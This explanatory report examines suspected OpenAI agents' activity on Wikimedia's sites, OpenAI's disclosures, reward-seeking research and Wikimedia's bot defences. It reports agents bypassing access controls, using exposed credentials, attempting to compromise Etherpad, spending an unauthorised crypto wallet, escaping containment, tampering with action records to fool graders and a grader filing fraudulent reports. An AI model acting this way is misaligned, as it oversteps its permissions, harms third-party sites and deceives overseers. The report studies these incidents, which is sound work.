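OpenAI's technical report links to a study that tests part of this explanation, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model that serves its user normally behaves like one that serves its grader, because the grader rewards what the user asked for. To tell them apart, the study taught versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, that the grader would reward one thing and that users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of one training run, and the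 later ones more often did what the grader would reward.

This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards pleasing its grader. It also fits the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, where they spent days trying to satisfy a check they wrongly believed the grader would make. But the study covered a single run without safety training, and o3 is not the model that drove the attack. The study also did not examine whether a model that tries to please its grader would misuse other people's websites.

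*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread in training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 attempts at tasks, spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward up to 100 times. If the attempts are spread over 1,000 environments instead, the trick can earn a reward only once, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn one in every environment. Developers vary their training to make models more generally useful, so they could be strengthening this habit unintentionally.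 The framework does not show that this happened to the agents in any of the incidents.

### Persistence and poor containment

A less alarming interpretation is that the agents were too persistent and OpenAI contained them badly. OpenAI's technical report tends towards this view, describing the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, long running times and messages from other agents happened to coincide. Better containment would have helped. When OpenAI later tested its model with the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

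That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when a developer runs so many agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the exposed credentials and shared them with the rest. The test also shows that the right setting suppresses the behaviour, but the model may still have the tendency. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

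The word "outlier" also fits poorly with the other cases. Agents went beyond their permissions while filling in spreadsheets, looking up facts and researching health statistics, and most of these tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Persistence explains why they kept trying, but it explains less well why at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated grader, not a person, which again points to the incentives in training.

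The two interpretations are compatible, and both probably apply to the agents on Wikimedia's sites if they were OpenAI's. Training may have inclined them to look for ways around obstacles, while weak controls let them do so. Persistence is enough to explain the test edits and the crawling, but the attempts to compromise Etherpad are closer to the behaviour that OpenAI found its training had rewarded.

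Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic has reported incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that began to cheat while working on mathematical problems. Januschewsky, citing The New York Times, says Meta has reported smaller cases. The cause is probably not unique to OpenAI, since these companies train their agents in broadly similar ways. OpenAI's incidents may have been larger because its controls were worse, but investigators have also looked much harder for its agents than for anyone else's.

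## What OpenAI said and did

OpenAI has publicly responded to Wikimedia in only a few sentences, without confirming or denying that the agents were its own. It has published far more about its agents' behaviour in general, some of which is relevant to what Wikimedia can expect to learn.

### The reply to Wikimedia

Greig reported that OpenAI did not answer The Record's request for comment on 5 October, the day Wikimedia published its statement. By the next day, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri had told Reuters that the company appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. According to Tuoi Tre News, he added that OpenAI would "continue to share relevant information as that work progresses".

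Pusateri did not say whose agents they were, and he did not dispute Wikimedia's conclusion, which he might have done if OpenAI had already had good reason to think it wrong. "Continue to share" could mean OpenAI had already given Wikimedia some information, but it could equally be a stock phrase.

On 7 October OpenAI told RIA Novosti that its investigation had not so far established any effect on Wikimedia's operations in May. The agency printed the reply in Russian, so OpenAI's exact words are uncertain. The agency's headline, that OpenAI had found no evidence of a link, is slightly stronger than the reply, because an investigation can find some evidence of a link without establishing one. Neither OpenAI nor Wikimedia appears to have published any results of their joint analysis since then.

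Wikimedia's statement said that OpenAI admits its agents behave "unpredictably" but must also acknowledge its responsibility to monitor and prevent the risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Pusateri's reply did not address that responsibility.

OpenAI had been more forthcoming with Australia. On 28 September it published an account acknowledging that its models had accessed four government bodies' websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that it also offered the country credits from a $1 billion fund and a taskforce that should report before January. The difference is partly due to timing, since OpenAI had known about the Australian activity since mid-August but may have seen Wikimedia's findings only a day or so before Pusateri commented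 on them.

### The dispute over the German wiki

A month earlier, critics had accused OpenAI of keeping quiet about DseWiki, the German programming wiki that its agents had used as a message board. When researchers published their report on 4 September, the company said it could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not reviewed. It also disputed that the activity was hacking, according to The Next Web.

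OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" in a post on X the next day, after Reuters had published its own story. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) repeated the agency's earlier finding that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. They had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face.

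Nolan reported that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. As Nolan describes it, the denial did not cover executives, so the accusation and the denial could both be true. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity. Reuters reported on 9 September that, several days later, the company still had not explained the delay.

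Besides the employees' accounts, there is other evidence that OpenAI knew. Addresses related to the company visited the wiki on 21 June, shortly before the agents stopped. If OpenAI understood then what it was looking at, it stayed silent for 76 days. But one team may have known while others did not, as happened with the message board that agents set up inside OpenAI's own systems. Poor communication could explain the silence in June and July, but it is a much less likely explanation for the last few weeks if Reuters is right that officials knew by then.

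OpenAI argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for AI behaviour that developers did not intend. No standard existed, but a company can warn a website's owner without one.

In its report of 26 August, OpenAI had come close to describing what happened on the wiki. It mentioned notes that agents left "in some external system", but used a hypothetical web address as its example and did not name any site where this had happened. Someone who ran a small wiki could have read the report without suspecting that agents might be writing on it.

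No American law required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. US Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague, Greg Casar, asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

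The European Union's AI Act is stricter, requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived in August, OpenAI had told a regulator but not the public. If it arrived in September, OpenAI may have missed the deadline, depending on when it learned of the activity and how serious the incident was under the Act.

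### The published cases

OpenAI began to publish more after the dispute. On 16 September it disclosed six cases and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October, with most from May or June.

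Some of the reports describe plainly what the agents did and why. In one case that Forlini describes, a government website blocked an agent that was looking for statistics. The agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It had found the wallet's details publicly available and reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

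OpenAI deserves credit for these reports, because outsiders could have seen the download or the payment but not the reasoning behind either. The reports are less helpful to website owners, who cannot rely on the page to find out whether agents visited their sites. OpenAI did not name the government site in the hospital case, and it could also report a case involving Wikimedia without naming Wikimedia.

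The format also suits single episodes with a clear breach, such as an attempt to compromise Etherpad. Hundreds of thousands of database queries would not be such a case, because each was a permitted use of a public service, even if together they helped to overload it.

### Notices to affected organisations

OpenAI also writes directly to organisations that its agents have affected. It reported on 30 September that it had notified more than 100 by 26 September. According to Zahn, it sends a notice if a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. The company says it prefers to notify in doubtful cases.

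It groups the cases so far into five types:

- getting around access controls
- using credentials that someone had left exposed
- injecting queries or commands into a site
- reaching the internal workings of running software
- "agent spam", which means posting on other people's websites

A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in or saw private information. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) accordingly referred to "unauthorized activity" rather than 100 breaches. OpenAI said that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied" to their internet access, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

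Wikimedia has not said whether it received a notice. The table compares Wikimedia's findings with OpenAI's criteria, assuming the agents were OpenAI's.

| What Wikimedia found | Would it call for a notice? |
|---|---|
| Test edits, and notes on Etherpad | Probably, as agent spam |
| Changes to a citation tool's settings | Probably, as agent spam or as an attempt to get around access controls |
| Failed attempts to compromise Etherpad | Unclear, because the criteria refer to controls that a model bypassed |
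| API requests, crawling and queries | Only if they affected the availability of a service |

OpenAI could hardly decide alone whether the traffic met its criteria. Its records might show that an agent's query to Wikidata timed out, but it would also have timed out if other people's scrapers had overloaded the database. Only Wikimedia can see the total load. To give notice of the outage, OpenAI would therefore have had to ask Wikimedia first or warn it on suspicion.

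Most of the activity on the wikis should have been easier to recognise, because every edit an agent saves leaves a plain record. If OpenAI sent no notice about the edits, it had probably either not found them yet or judged them too trivial to report. Wikimedia says it began its investigation because of public reports, which makes an earlier notice from OpenAI less likely but doesn't rule one out.

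OpenAI notified the Australian agencies between 10 and 24 September, 84 to 98 days after an agent got into the Medicare portal and roughly four to six weeks after the company discovered the access. Wikimedia generally deletes or anonymises visitors' network addresses within 90 days, so a notice to Wikimedia with the same delay would have arrived around the time that evidence was being removed.

### The search through OpenAI's records

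The notices depend on OpenAI's month-by-month review of about 50 petabytes of training and testing records. The review uses about 7,000 specialised processors, which cost more than $500,000 a day.

Zahn explains that OpenAI starts with a broad search, then AI models narrow down the results in three passes, and human investigators examine what remains. Filtering like this is the only practical method for so much material, since OpenAI estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read the equivalent amount of plain text. But each pass may discard some real incidents. If every pass kept 90% of them and the passes made unrelated mistakes, about 73% would reach a human (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 90% is invented for illustration, because OpenAI's actual error rates are not public.

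Two of OpenAI's published cases show that AI reviewers can be unreliable. In the hospital case, the model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. In the case from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. The models that search the records may be better at their task. Human investigators can correct these models' false alarms, but not omissions that keep a case from reaching them.

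A search for misconduct would be likely to find the attempts on Etherpad, especially if the agents had written about their plans in their reasoning. It could easily miss the queries that may have contributed to the outage, because an agent that asks Wikidata for a list of hospitals is doing what its developer intended, and its reasoning may contain no sign of misconduct. To count such queries, OpenAI would have to search its records for Wikimedia's web addresses, including the records of agents that had not misbehaved. That should take much less computation than having AI models judge every transcript, and the joint analysis may already include it.

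How much weight to give OpenAI's reply of 7 October depends on how the company had searched its records. If it had searched all its records from early May by destination and found few queries, its failure to establish an effect would be good evidence that its agents played little part. If it had searched only for misconduct, or had not yet reached the May records, the reply would be very weak evidence. OpenAI has not said publicly which it had done.

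About a month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to find more cases and send more notices. It later notified the New South Wales government about a state website, the sixth Australian government site covered by a notice, according to Bot Mutiny.

### New controls and two pauses in training

OpenAI has paused training of its latest models twice since July. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release. By 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

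The new rules require OpenAI to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. When the monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is impossible.

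These controls address the causes that OpenAI found for the Hugging Face attack. They would probably catch an agent that planned to break into a notepad, but not one that wrote a slow database query, which would contain nothing for the monitor to flag. They may also become less effective because, as Nolan reported, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

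OpenAI announced the second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' conduct on US government websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) instead cites OpenAI's incident report, which linked the pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Both the review and the escape could have contributed to the decision. The escape is more worrying because it happened after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation.

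The company said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. It is unclear whether or when this second pause ended, though it may have ended in stages, as the first did. Other work evidently continued, since the misbehaving grader was active on 6 October.

The pauses in OpenAI's training are not direct evidence of what agents did in May, but they could help Wikimedia test whether it attributed the traffic correctly. Traffic from the training should have fallen when the training stopped. If requests with the same features continued at the same rate throughout both pauses, they probably came from somewhere else, or from OpenAI's tests and products. If the requests fell, that would be only moderate evidence that they came from OpenAI, since other developers may have restricted their agents at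 about the same time.

OpenAI says in its published cases that it has blocked models from reaching the live internet during training or evaluation. This is probably the most useful measure for a site like Wikimedia's. If the block holds, agents in training can no longer send queries to Wikidata or save edits in a sandbox, whatever they have learned to do. The block does not apply to agents that OpenAI's customers use, and the escape on 20 September shows that restrictions do not always hold in practice.

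### The outside review and its limits

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack in more detail than AI companies usually allow. It invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, and worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its own account. Redwood Research called the exercise "an excellent precedent". It wrote that the transcripts OpenAI shared were unredacted, and that OpenAI gave the investigators unusually high usage limits so they could analyse them quickly. The investigators used this access to challenge OpenAI's explanation of why its agents had attacked.

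But OpenAI set the terms of the review, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July. METR says the review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation process and planned remedies. Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage was already gone and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. He is right about the shortage of time, but more than a thousand complete transcripts were still a lot of evidence.

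The investigators also did not assess how OpenAI searches its own records. Wikimedia will have to rely on that search for any answer OpenAI gives about what happened in May.

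## Wikimedia's rules and defences against unwanted agents

Wikimedia lets anyone read, copy and edit almost everything it hosts, so most of its defences classify visitors rather than block them. Engineers set rules on identification and speed to protect the servers, while volunteers decide which programs may edit. Both work best when operators identify their programs honestly. Whoever ran the agents that Wikimedia found evidently had not done so, because otherwise the agents would have been easy to trace.

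### The user-agent policy

A program that isn't a web browser must send a user-agent string with a distinctive name and an email or web address for its operator. The Wikimedia Foundation explains in its API guidelines that staff may contact an operator to discuss a limit or an exception, but can do so only if the string includes current contact details.

For years Wikimedia barely enforced this. In the summer of 2025 its engineers decided that their "exceedingly liberal" approach was no longer sustainable, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy*. They planned to allow programs that sent no user-agent string only one request a second per address from 11 August, and to block them a week later. Programs that sent only the default name of a common software library had until 25 August.

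The new rules soon affected some of Wikimedia's own volunteers. The query service began refusing requests from the Android app for Wikimedia Commons, although the app's developers believed it had long sent a proper string. The app used two pieces of software to make requests, and only one added the string. People also could not log in to Wikimedia's community blog. The engineers temporarily exempted the blog from the policy and exempted the query service altogether.

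The query service raised a further problem because a researcher can write a query on another organisation's database that fetches part of its answer from Wikidata. The other database sends the request, and the researcher often can't change the request's user-agent string, according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator. Staff later wrote there that they had agreed to revoke the exception.

The policy catches careless programs much more reliably than evasive ones, because a program can easily get past it by sending a false user-agent string. An AI agent that operates a real browser does not even need a false string, because the browser sends its own ordinary one.

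### Robots.txt and the robot policy

A crawler can ignore robots.txt because the file does not block access to the pages it lists. The Signpost noted that OpenAI claims to respect robots.txt with GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training data. That claim does not cover an agent that opens Wikidata during a task, and such an agent may never request the file.

Wikimedia's robot policy adds speed limits. It was not updated between 2009 and 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*. The table lists the main limits from the December 2025 version of Wikitech's *Robot policy*. The REST API delivers page content, and the Action API handles a wider range of operations, including edits.

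| What the program uses | Requests in progress at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wiki pages | Fewer than 10 | Below 20 a second |
| REST API | Fewer than 5 | Below 10 a second |
| Action API, not logged in | 1 | Below 5 a second |
| Action API, logged in | 3 | 10 a second |
| Images and other media | 2 | 25 megabits a second |
| Other services, such as the bug tracker | 1 | At least a second between requests |

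The limits apply to all of Wikimedia's sites together, so a crawler can't get a larger allowance by spreading its requests over 300 language editions. Wikimedia may slow down a bot that exceeds the limits, and may block one that keeps trying to get around them or threatens the sites' stability.

These rules limit the volume of requests, which was only part of the problem with the agents. Etherpad presumably counts as one of the "other services", so a program could spend hours trying to compromise it at one request a second without exceeding the limit.

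### Limits on the APIs

On 2 March 2026 Wikimedia announced limits that its servers would enforce across all its APIs. About a third of API requests came from unidentified sources, and Wikimedia wanted to reduce that share. Under the announcement, copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), limits would be low for anonymous requests and higher for programs that identified themselves. This reversed advice in the old robot policy, which had discouraged programs from logging in because anonymous requests are easier to cache.

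The first limits took effect on 12 March, according to a message on Wikimedia's technical mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026). That month, MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* listed hourly limits of 500 requests for a client identified only by its network address, 1,000 for a logged-out browser and 10,000 for a logged-in bot. Bots approved by a wiki's community, clients well known to the foundation and tools that volunteers run on Wikimedia's own cloud were exempt.

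By 4 May Wikimedia had rolled out a second phase and switched from hourly to per-minute limits, with the aim of smoothing traffic, according to Wikipedia's Tech News (2026). In late April, Arias Mallo (2026), in *Wikipedia returning 429 for some images*, quoted documentation that set the limit for a logged-out browser at 200 requests a minute. Under the March limit, a client could have used its hourly allowance of 1,000 requests in one minute, whereas the later limit allowed only 200 in any minute but up to 12,000 in an hour.

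Tech News also reported that Wikimedia had identified around 64% of automated API traffic, leaving 36% unidentified. This is slightly more than the third that Wikimedia had earlier wanted to reduce, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one seems to be a share of all API requests, not just automated ones.

An operator can send many requests within such limits by spreading them across many addresses. At 200 requests a minute, five million API requests would take about 17 days from one address, or 25 minutes from a thousand. The agents could therefore have made the "millions" of API requests that Wikimedia counted without any address exceeding its limit, provided they looked like logged-out browsers. Wikimedia has not said whether they exceeded a limit.

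The query service has its own throttling, but this did not prevent the May outage. Limiting the number of requests does little to protect the service from slow queries.

Most wikis also limit logged-out users to eight edits a minute. This slows a vandal who uses a script, but the limit is well above the average rate of the agents on the German programming wiki DseWiki, which made about 13,000 edits in a week. A single editor working at the limit could make that many in 27 hours.

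### Blocks and bot detection

Wikimedia's engineers can refuse traffic by its IP address, its user-agent string or other features its requests share. Volunteer administrators have a narrower power. They can stop an account or a range of IP addresses from editing, but not from reading.

Blocking only edits from Microsoft's Azure cloud would have been quite effective on DseWiki, where almost all the suspected agent edits came from Azure. Such a block would inconvenience hardly anyone, since few people edit an encyclopedia from a rented server. Blocking all reading from Azure would be far more disruptive, because researchers and companies run legitimate tools on it. With either block, the DseWiki agents could still have switched to other clouds or Tor.

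Some scrapers hide more effectively by using residential proxies, which pass their traffic through devices in people's homes. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dr Strangebot* (2026), a Wikimedia engineer's description of a talk, gives the example of a smart plug making 30 GB of internet traffic. If engineers block the household's address, they also block the people who live there, who probably don't know that their device is being used for scraping. OpenAI's agents are not known to have used residential proxies.

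In May 2026 Wikimedia decided to extend hCaptcha, an outside bot-detection service, to all its wikis. Tech News reported on 18 May that in a trial on English, French, Japanese and a few other Wikipedias, the service had detected and deterred "some bad-faith automated activity" and given volunteers signals to investigate. Wikimedia expected the rollout to take a few weeks, so some of the agents may have made their test edits before hCaptcha reached the wiki they were using. An agent that operates a real browser is also probably harder to detect than a simple script.

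### When a block catches the wrong user

A block strict enough to stop nearly every scraper also catches people who have done nothing wrong. In January 2026, Wikimedia's emergency block on the query service caught a program that made only two requests an hour. A rate limit would not have stopped it, since even the lowest limit Wikimedia set in March allowed 500 an hour. The block must have been based on the program's characteristics rather than the number of requests it made.

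Blocking such a program does almost nothing to protect the database. A scraper that sends ten queries a second makes 36,000 an hour, the same number as 18,000 programs that each make two. If engineers blocked all 18,000 programs by mistake, they would spare the database about as many queries as by blocking the one scraper, but they would cut off 18,000 users.

Mistakes of this kind are also easy for engineers to miss. They had noticed that an earlier version of the block was too broad because the total number of queries fell sharply. The loss of a few hundred small users would not show up in that total, so engineers have to rely on those users to complain. Some users can't tell what has happened. When Wikimedia began enforcing its user-agent policy, it sent the explanation as plain text to programs designed to receive structured data. Some programs failed to read it, and users of OpenRefine,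 a tool for cleaning up data, never saw why their requests had failed.

The engineer was still right to act quickly in January. With the whole service down, the small program would have got no answers either. The avoidable harm came later, when the service was working again but the rule was still too strict. Engineers could reduce such harm by making emergency blocks expire automatically unless someone decides to renew them.

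Honest operators also ran into other filters that winter:

- **An image app.** In late December 2025 the developer of CommonsFinder, an iPhone app, found that Wikimedia refused its requests for full-size images, even a single one. The app sent a name and a web address, as the policy requires. When he replaced them with the string of the Firefox browser, the images loaded, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *HTTP 429 error on original image requests on Commons*.
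- **Volunteers' editing bots.** Pywikibot, a framework that hundreds of bot operators use, named the operator's user page in a short form that the policy accepted but the filter did not recognise. An engineer estimated that the limits affected only about 5% of requests with such strings, and a colleague soon changed the filter, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *All github action tests of Pywikibot fails due to 429 status code* (2026) records.
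- **A copy of Wikidata.** The company Geneea, which keeps its own copy up to date, reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that Wikimedia had begun to refuse its steady traffic around the turn of the year. Its string included a name, a website and an email address.

The CommonsFinder case is the most troubling of the three, because the filter refused a true label and accepted a false one. The developer and others worked out that the filter gave weight to the Referer header, which identifies the page a request came from and which the app did not send. A Wikimedia engineer told another affected user that the refusals were a bug and fixed it on 12 January, though the developer still saw occasional failures a week later. An agent that tried one setting after another until a request succeeded could also end up posing as a browser.

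Wikimedia grants exceptions to operators who ask. Wiki Education, which supports university courses that edit Wikipedia, got one for its dashboard after supplying the addresses its requests came from, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching*. This process suits an organisation with a developer better than someone who wants to run one script for an afternoon. When Wikimedia announced the API limits, Sohom Datta objected on Wikitech-l that a contributor who faced a month-long discussion just to retrieve some data might not bother. The reply was that the allowance for logged-in users should be enough for most people.

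*Wikidata reconciliation service* (Magdinier, 2026) reports weeks of errors and incomplete results in the service that OpenRefine uses to match names in a spreadsheet with Wikidata items. In a 2024 survey, 44% of OpenRefine's users said they relied on this service. The errors came at about the time of the new API limits, but it is unclear how much the limits had to do with them.

### Approval of editing bots

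Wikipedia's rule for bots that edit is older and simpler than any of these filters. The operator must disclose the bot, and the community must approve it. On the English Wikipedia, the operator files a public request describing the task, and experienced volunteers usually want a trial before they agree. An approved bot's account gets a "bot flag", which now also exempts it from the API limits on every Wikimedia wiki.

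The software doesn't force bot operators to apply for approval. Anyone can edit unless an administrator has blocked them, and a bot that edits slowly looks much like a newcomer. Volunteers enforce the rule afterwards by undoing edits and blocking accounts.

The procedure also assumes that an operator knows in advance what the bot will do, such as correcting a common misspelling, but an agent decides what to edit as it goes along. Probably no one at OpenAI had planned the sandbox edits, and if so, the company could hardly have described them in an application. Responsibility is still clear under the rule, because an operator who can't say what an agent will do has no approval to let it edit.

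### English Wikipedia's ban on machine-written articles

Volunteers also make the rules about what articles may contain, and each language edition has its own. At the start of 2026, the English Wikipedia's guideline was that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". Administrators could delete a new page without discussion if it had obvious signs of unreviewed machine writing, such as references to works that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) described a long debate, then still under way, about a stronger guideline.

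In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, extending an earlier rule that did not cover existing articles. Editors can still use a model to look for mistakes that they then check themselves. Bjork-James reports that the editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 search a month of featured articles, Wikipedia's best, for errors. It flagged 56 possible errors, and he confirmed 38 (68%).

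Volunteers can enforce the ban only when they recognise machine writing. They can easily spot invented references, but fluent text with real sources is harder to recognise, and a person who pastes it in under an ordinary account may never be caught.

The best-known agent that volunteers have blocked, which used the account TomWikiAssist, was open about being an AI agent. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, created it to write and edit articles on topics it chose. CyberPings' *Wikipedia AI Agent Ban Sparks Concerns Over Bot Behavior* reports that Wikipedia banned the agent for violating its rules, and that the agent then complained publicly about the ban.

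OpenAI's agents pose a different problem for volunteers than TomWikiAssist did. Jacobs had built TomWikiAssist to contribute to the encyclopedia, so its edits appeared in articles, where other editors could judge them. It used a recognisable account, and editors had a person to talk to about it. The agents that Wikimedia found in October left almost all their edits in sandboxes, and it took an investigation to work out who operated them. They broke the rule on bot approval. The ban on machine-written articles would not have applied to most of what they did, because they were not writing articles.

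Blocking individual accounts is also less effective against agents like these, which used 3,700 different names on DseWiki.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

The foundation sells companies high-volume read access to Wikimedia's content through a separate set of APIs called Wikimedia Enterprise. Researchers and community projects can ask for free access. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* also lists the search engine Ecosia and two smaller AI companies, Pleias and ProRata, as customers, but does not list OpenAI.

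Khattar and Kostakis note that one can read the deals narrowly, as a way to recover costs. On that reading they make sense, because a company that takes a steady feed of articles has less reason to scrape millions of pages, and it pays for the servers that deliver the articles.

However, a contract with a company doesn't determine where its agents go. Suppose OpenAI paid for Enterprise to collect training data. An agent using a browser to look up hospitals in Ohio would still open the public website or query Wikidata, unless OpenAI had connected it to the paid feed and closed the other routes. The feed may not meet the agent's needs, since it supplies articles and can't answer new questions as a database can, and it gives the agent no reason to avoid Etherpad.

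The decision is therefore OpenAI's to make when it sets up an agent's tools. It could give its agents a local copy of Wikidata, which Wikimedia offers for download, and block their access to the live query service. This would protect the service from those agents whether or not OpenAI bought anything.

### What Wikimedia asked for in October

In its statement of 5 October, Wikimedia asked, at a minimum, for AI systems that nonprofit site owners "can easily identify" and for those owners to have a choice in how the systems use their services. The user-agent policy already requires something close to the first. The second would let Wikimedia, for example, allow an AI company's agents to read articles but not edit them, or send the agents to Enterprise when the query service is busy.

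The statement does not say how an AI company should identify its agents, and Wikimedia cannot compel a company to do so. According to Bot Mutiny, Wikimedia acknowledges that agents pose "challenges that no one has solutions for". The demand for identification also fits plans that Wikimedia had made well before October. In those plans, Petrillo and Müller described tiers of access, with limits that Wikimedia could enforce across all its systems.

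According to Bot Mutiny, the statement announced no new block, limit or editing rule. Wikimedia had already started enforcing the user-agent policy in August 2025 and the API limits in March 2026, and had begun using hCaptcha more widely in May. The demand to AI companies is the only proposal that clearly dates from October. The work with OpenAI to analyse the agents' activity is also new, but it does not keep any agent out. Wikimedia may have tightened its filters since then without announcing it, because a detailed public description would help scrapers avoid them.

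### Signed requests

Wikimedia already asks operators of large crawlers to publish their network addresses, as Wikitech's *Bot traffic* explains. Such a list, like the one OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT-User, exposes scrapers that falsely use a well-known crawler's name. But operators have to keep the list up to date, and it is less useful when they share addresses with other customers of the same cloud provider.

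A newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, replaces the address with a digital signature. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature, as specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* explains. A scraper using OpenAI's name cannot produce OpenAI's signature without the secret key.

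The proposal is still a draft. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) was written by engineers at Cloudflare and Google and published in September 2026 by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Companies had already begun using the method. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT agent and Operator, two products that browse the web for customers, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai can verify such signatures.

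A signature covers at least the name of the site, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and details of the key. TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth signs the sender* points out that the type of request, the page and the content are optional. A minimal signature could show Wikimedia that OpenAI had signed a request to Wikidata, but would not by itself guarantee that nobody had changed the request from a search into an edit on the way. Wikimedia would want operators to sign the optional parts too.

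The more serious limitation is that a missing signature doesn't identify the sender, which may be a reader, a student's script or an AI agent whose operator didn't sign its requests. If the agents Wikimedia found came from training or testing, as those in OpenAI's other known incidents did, signatures on OpenAI's products would not have helped unless the company also signed its training and testing traffic. If OpenAI ran 1,000 agents and signed the requests of 990, Wikimedia could identify and limit those 990, but the other ten might well include the ones that had escaped their restrictions.

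OpenAI could come closer to signing every agent request by adding the signature where traffic leaves its network, whatever software the agent used or wrote. An agent that reached the internet by another route would still send unsigned requests. If an agent used Wikimedia's citation tool as a proxy, Wikimedia could recognise the agent by its signature, but the site the agent was trying to reach could not.

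Wikimedia could try to close the gap by refusing every program that doesn't sign its requests. But it would then have to tell programs from people, which its filters already struggle to do. It would also turn away volunteers who have never heard of Web Bot Auth, probably including the owner of the program that made two requests an hour.

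## Who should bear the cost and the liability

The burden of the agents' activity has so far fallen on Wikimedia's donors, staff and volunteers and, if the agents contributed to the outage, on people who could not use the query service during it. Whether OpenAI should pay for this harm is both a moral and a legal question, and the answers can differ because a company can be to blame for harm that the law does not require it to pay for.

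### Wikimedia's case against the AI companies

Deckelmann argued in Wikimedia's statement that AI companies do too little to secure their systems and that the burden "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations". She called the open web "a public good" and wrote that Wikimedia was "already paying for costs that come with the increased activity", as Muncaster reported.

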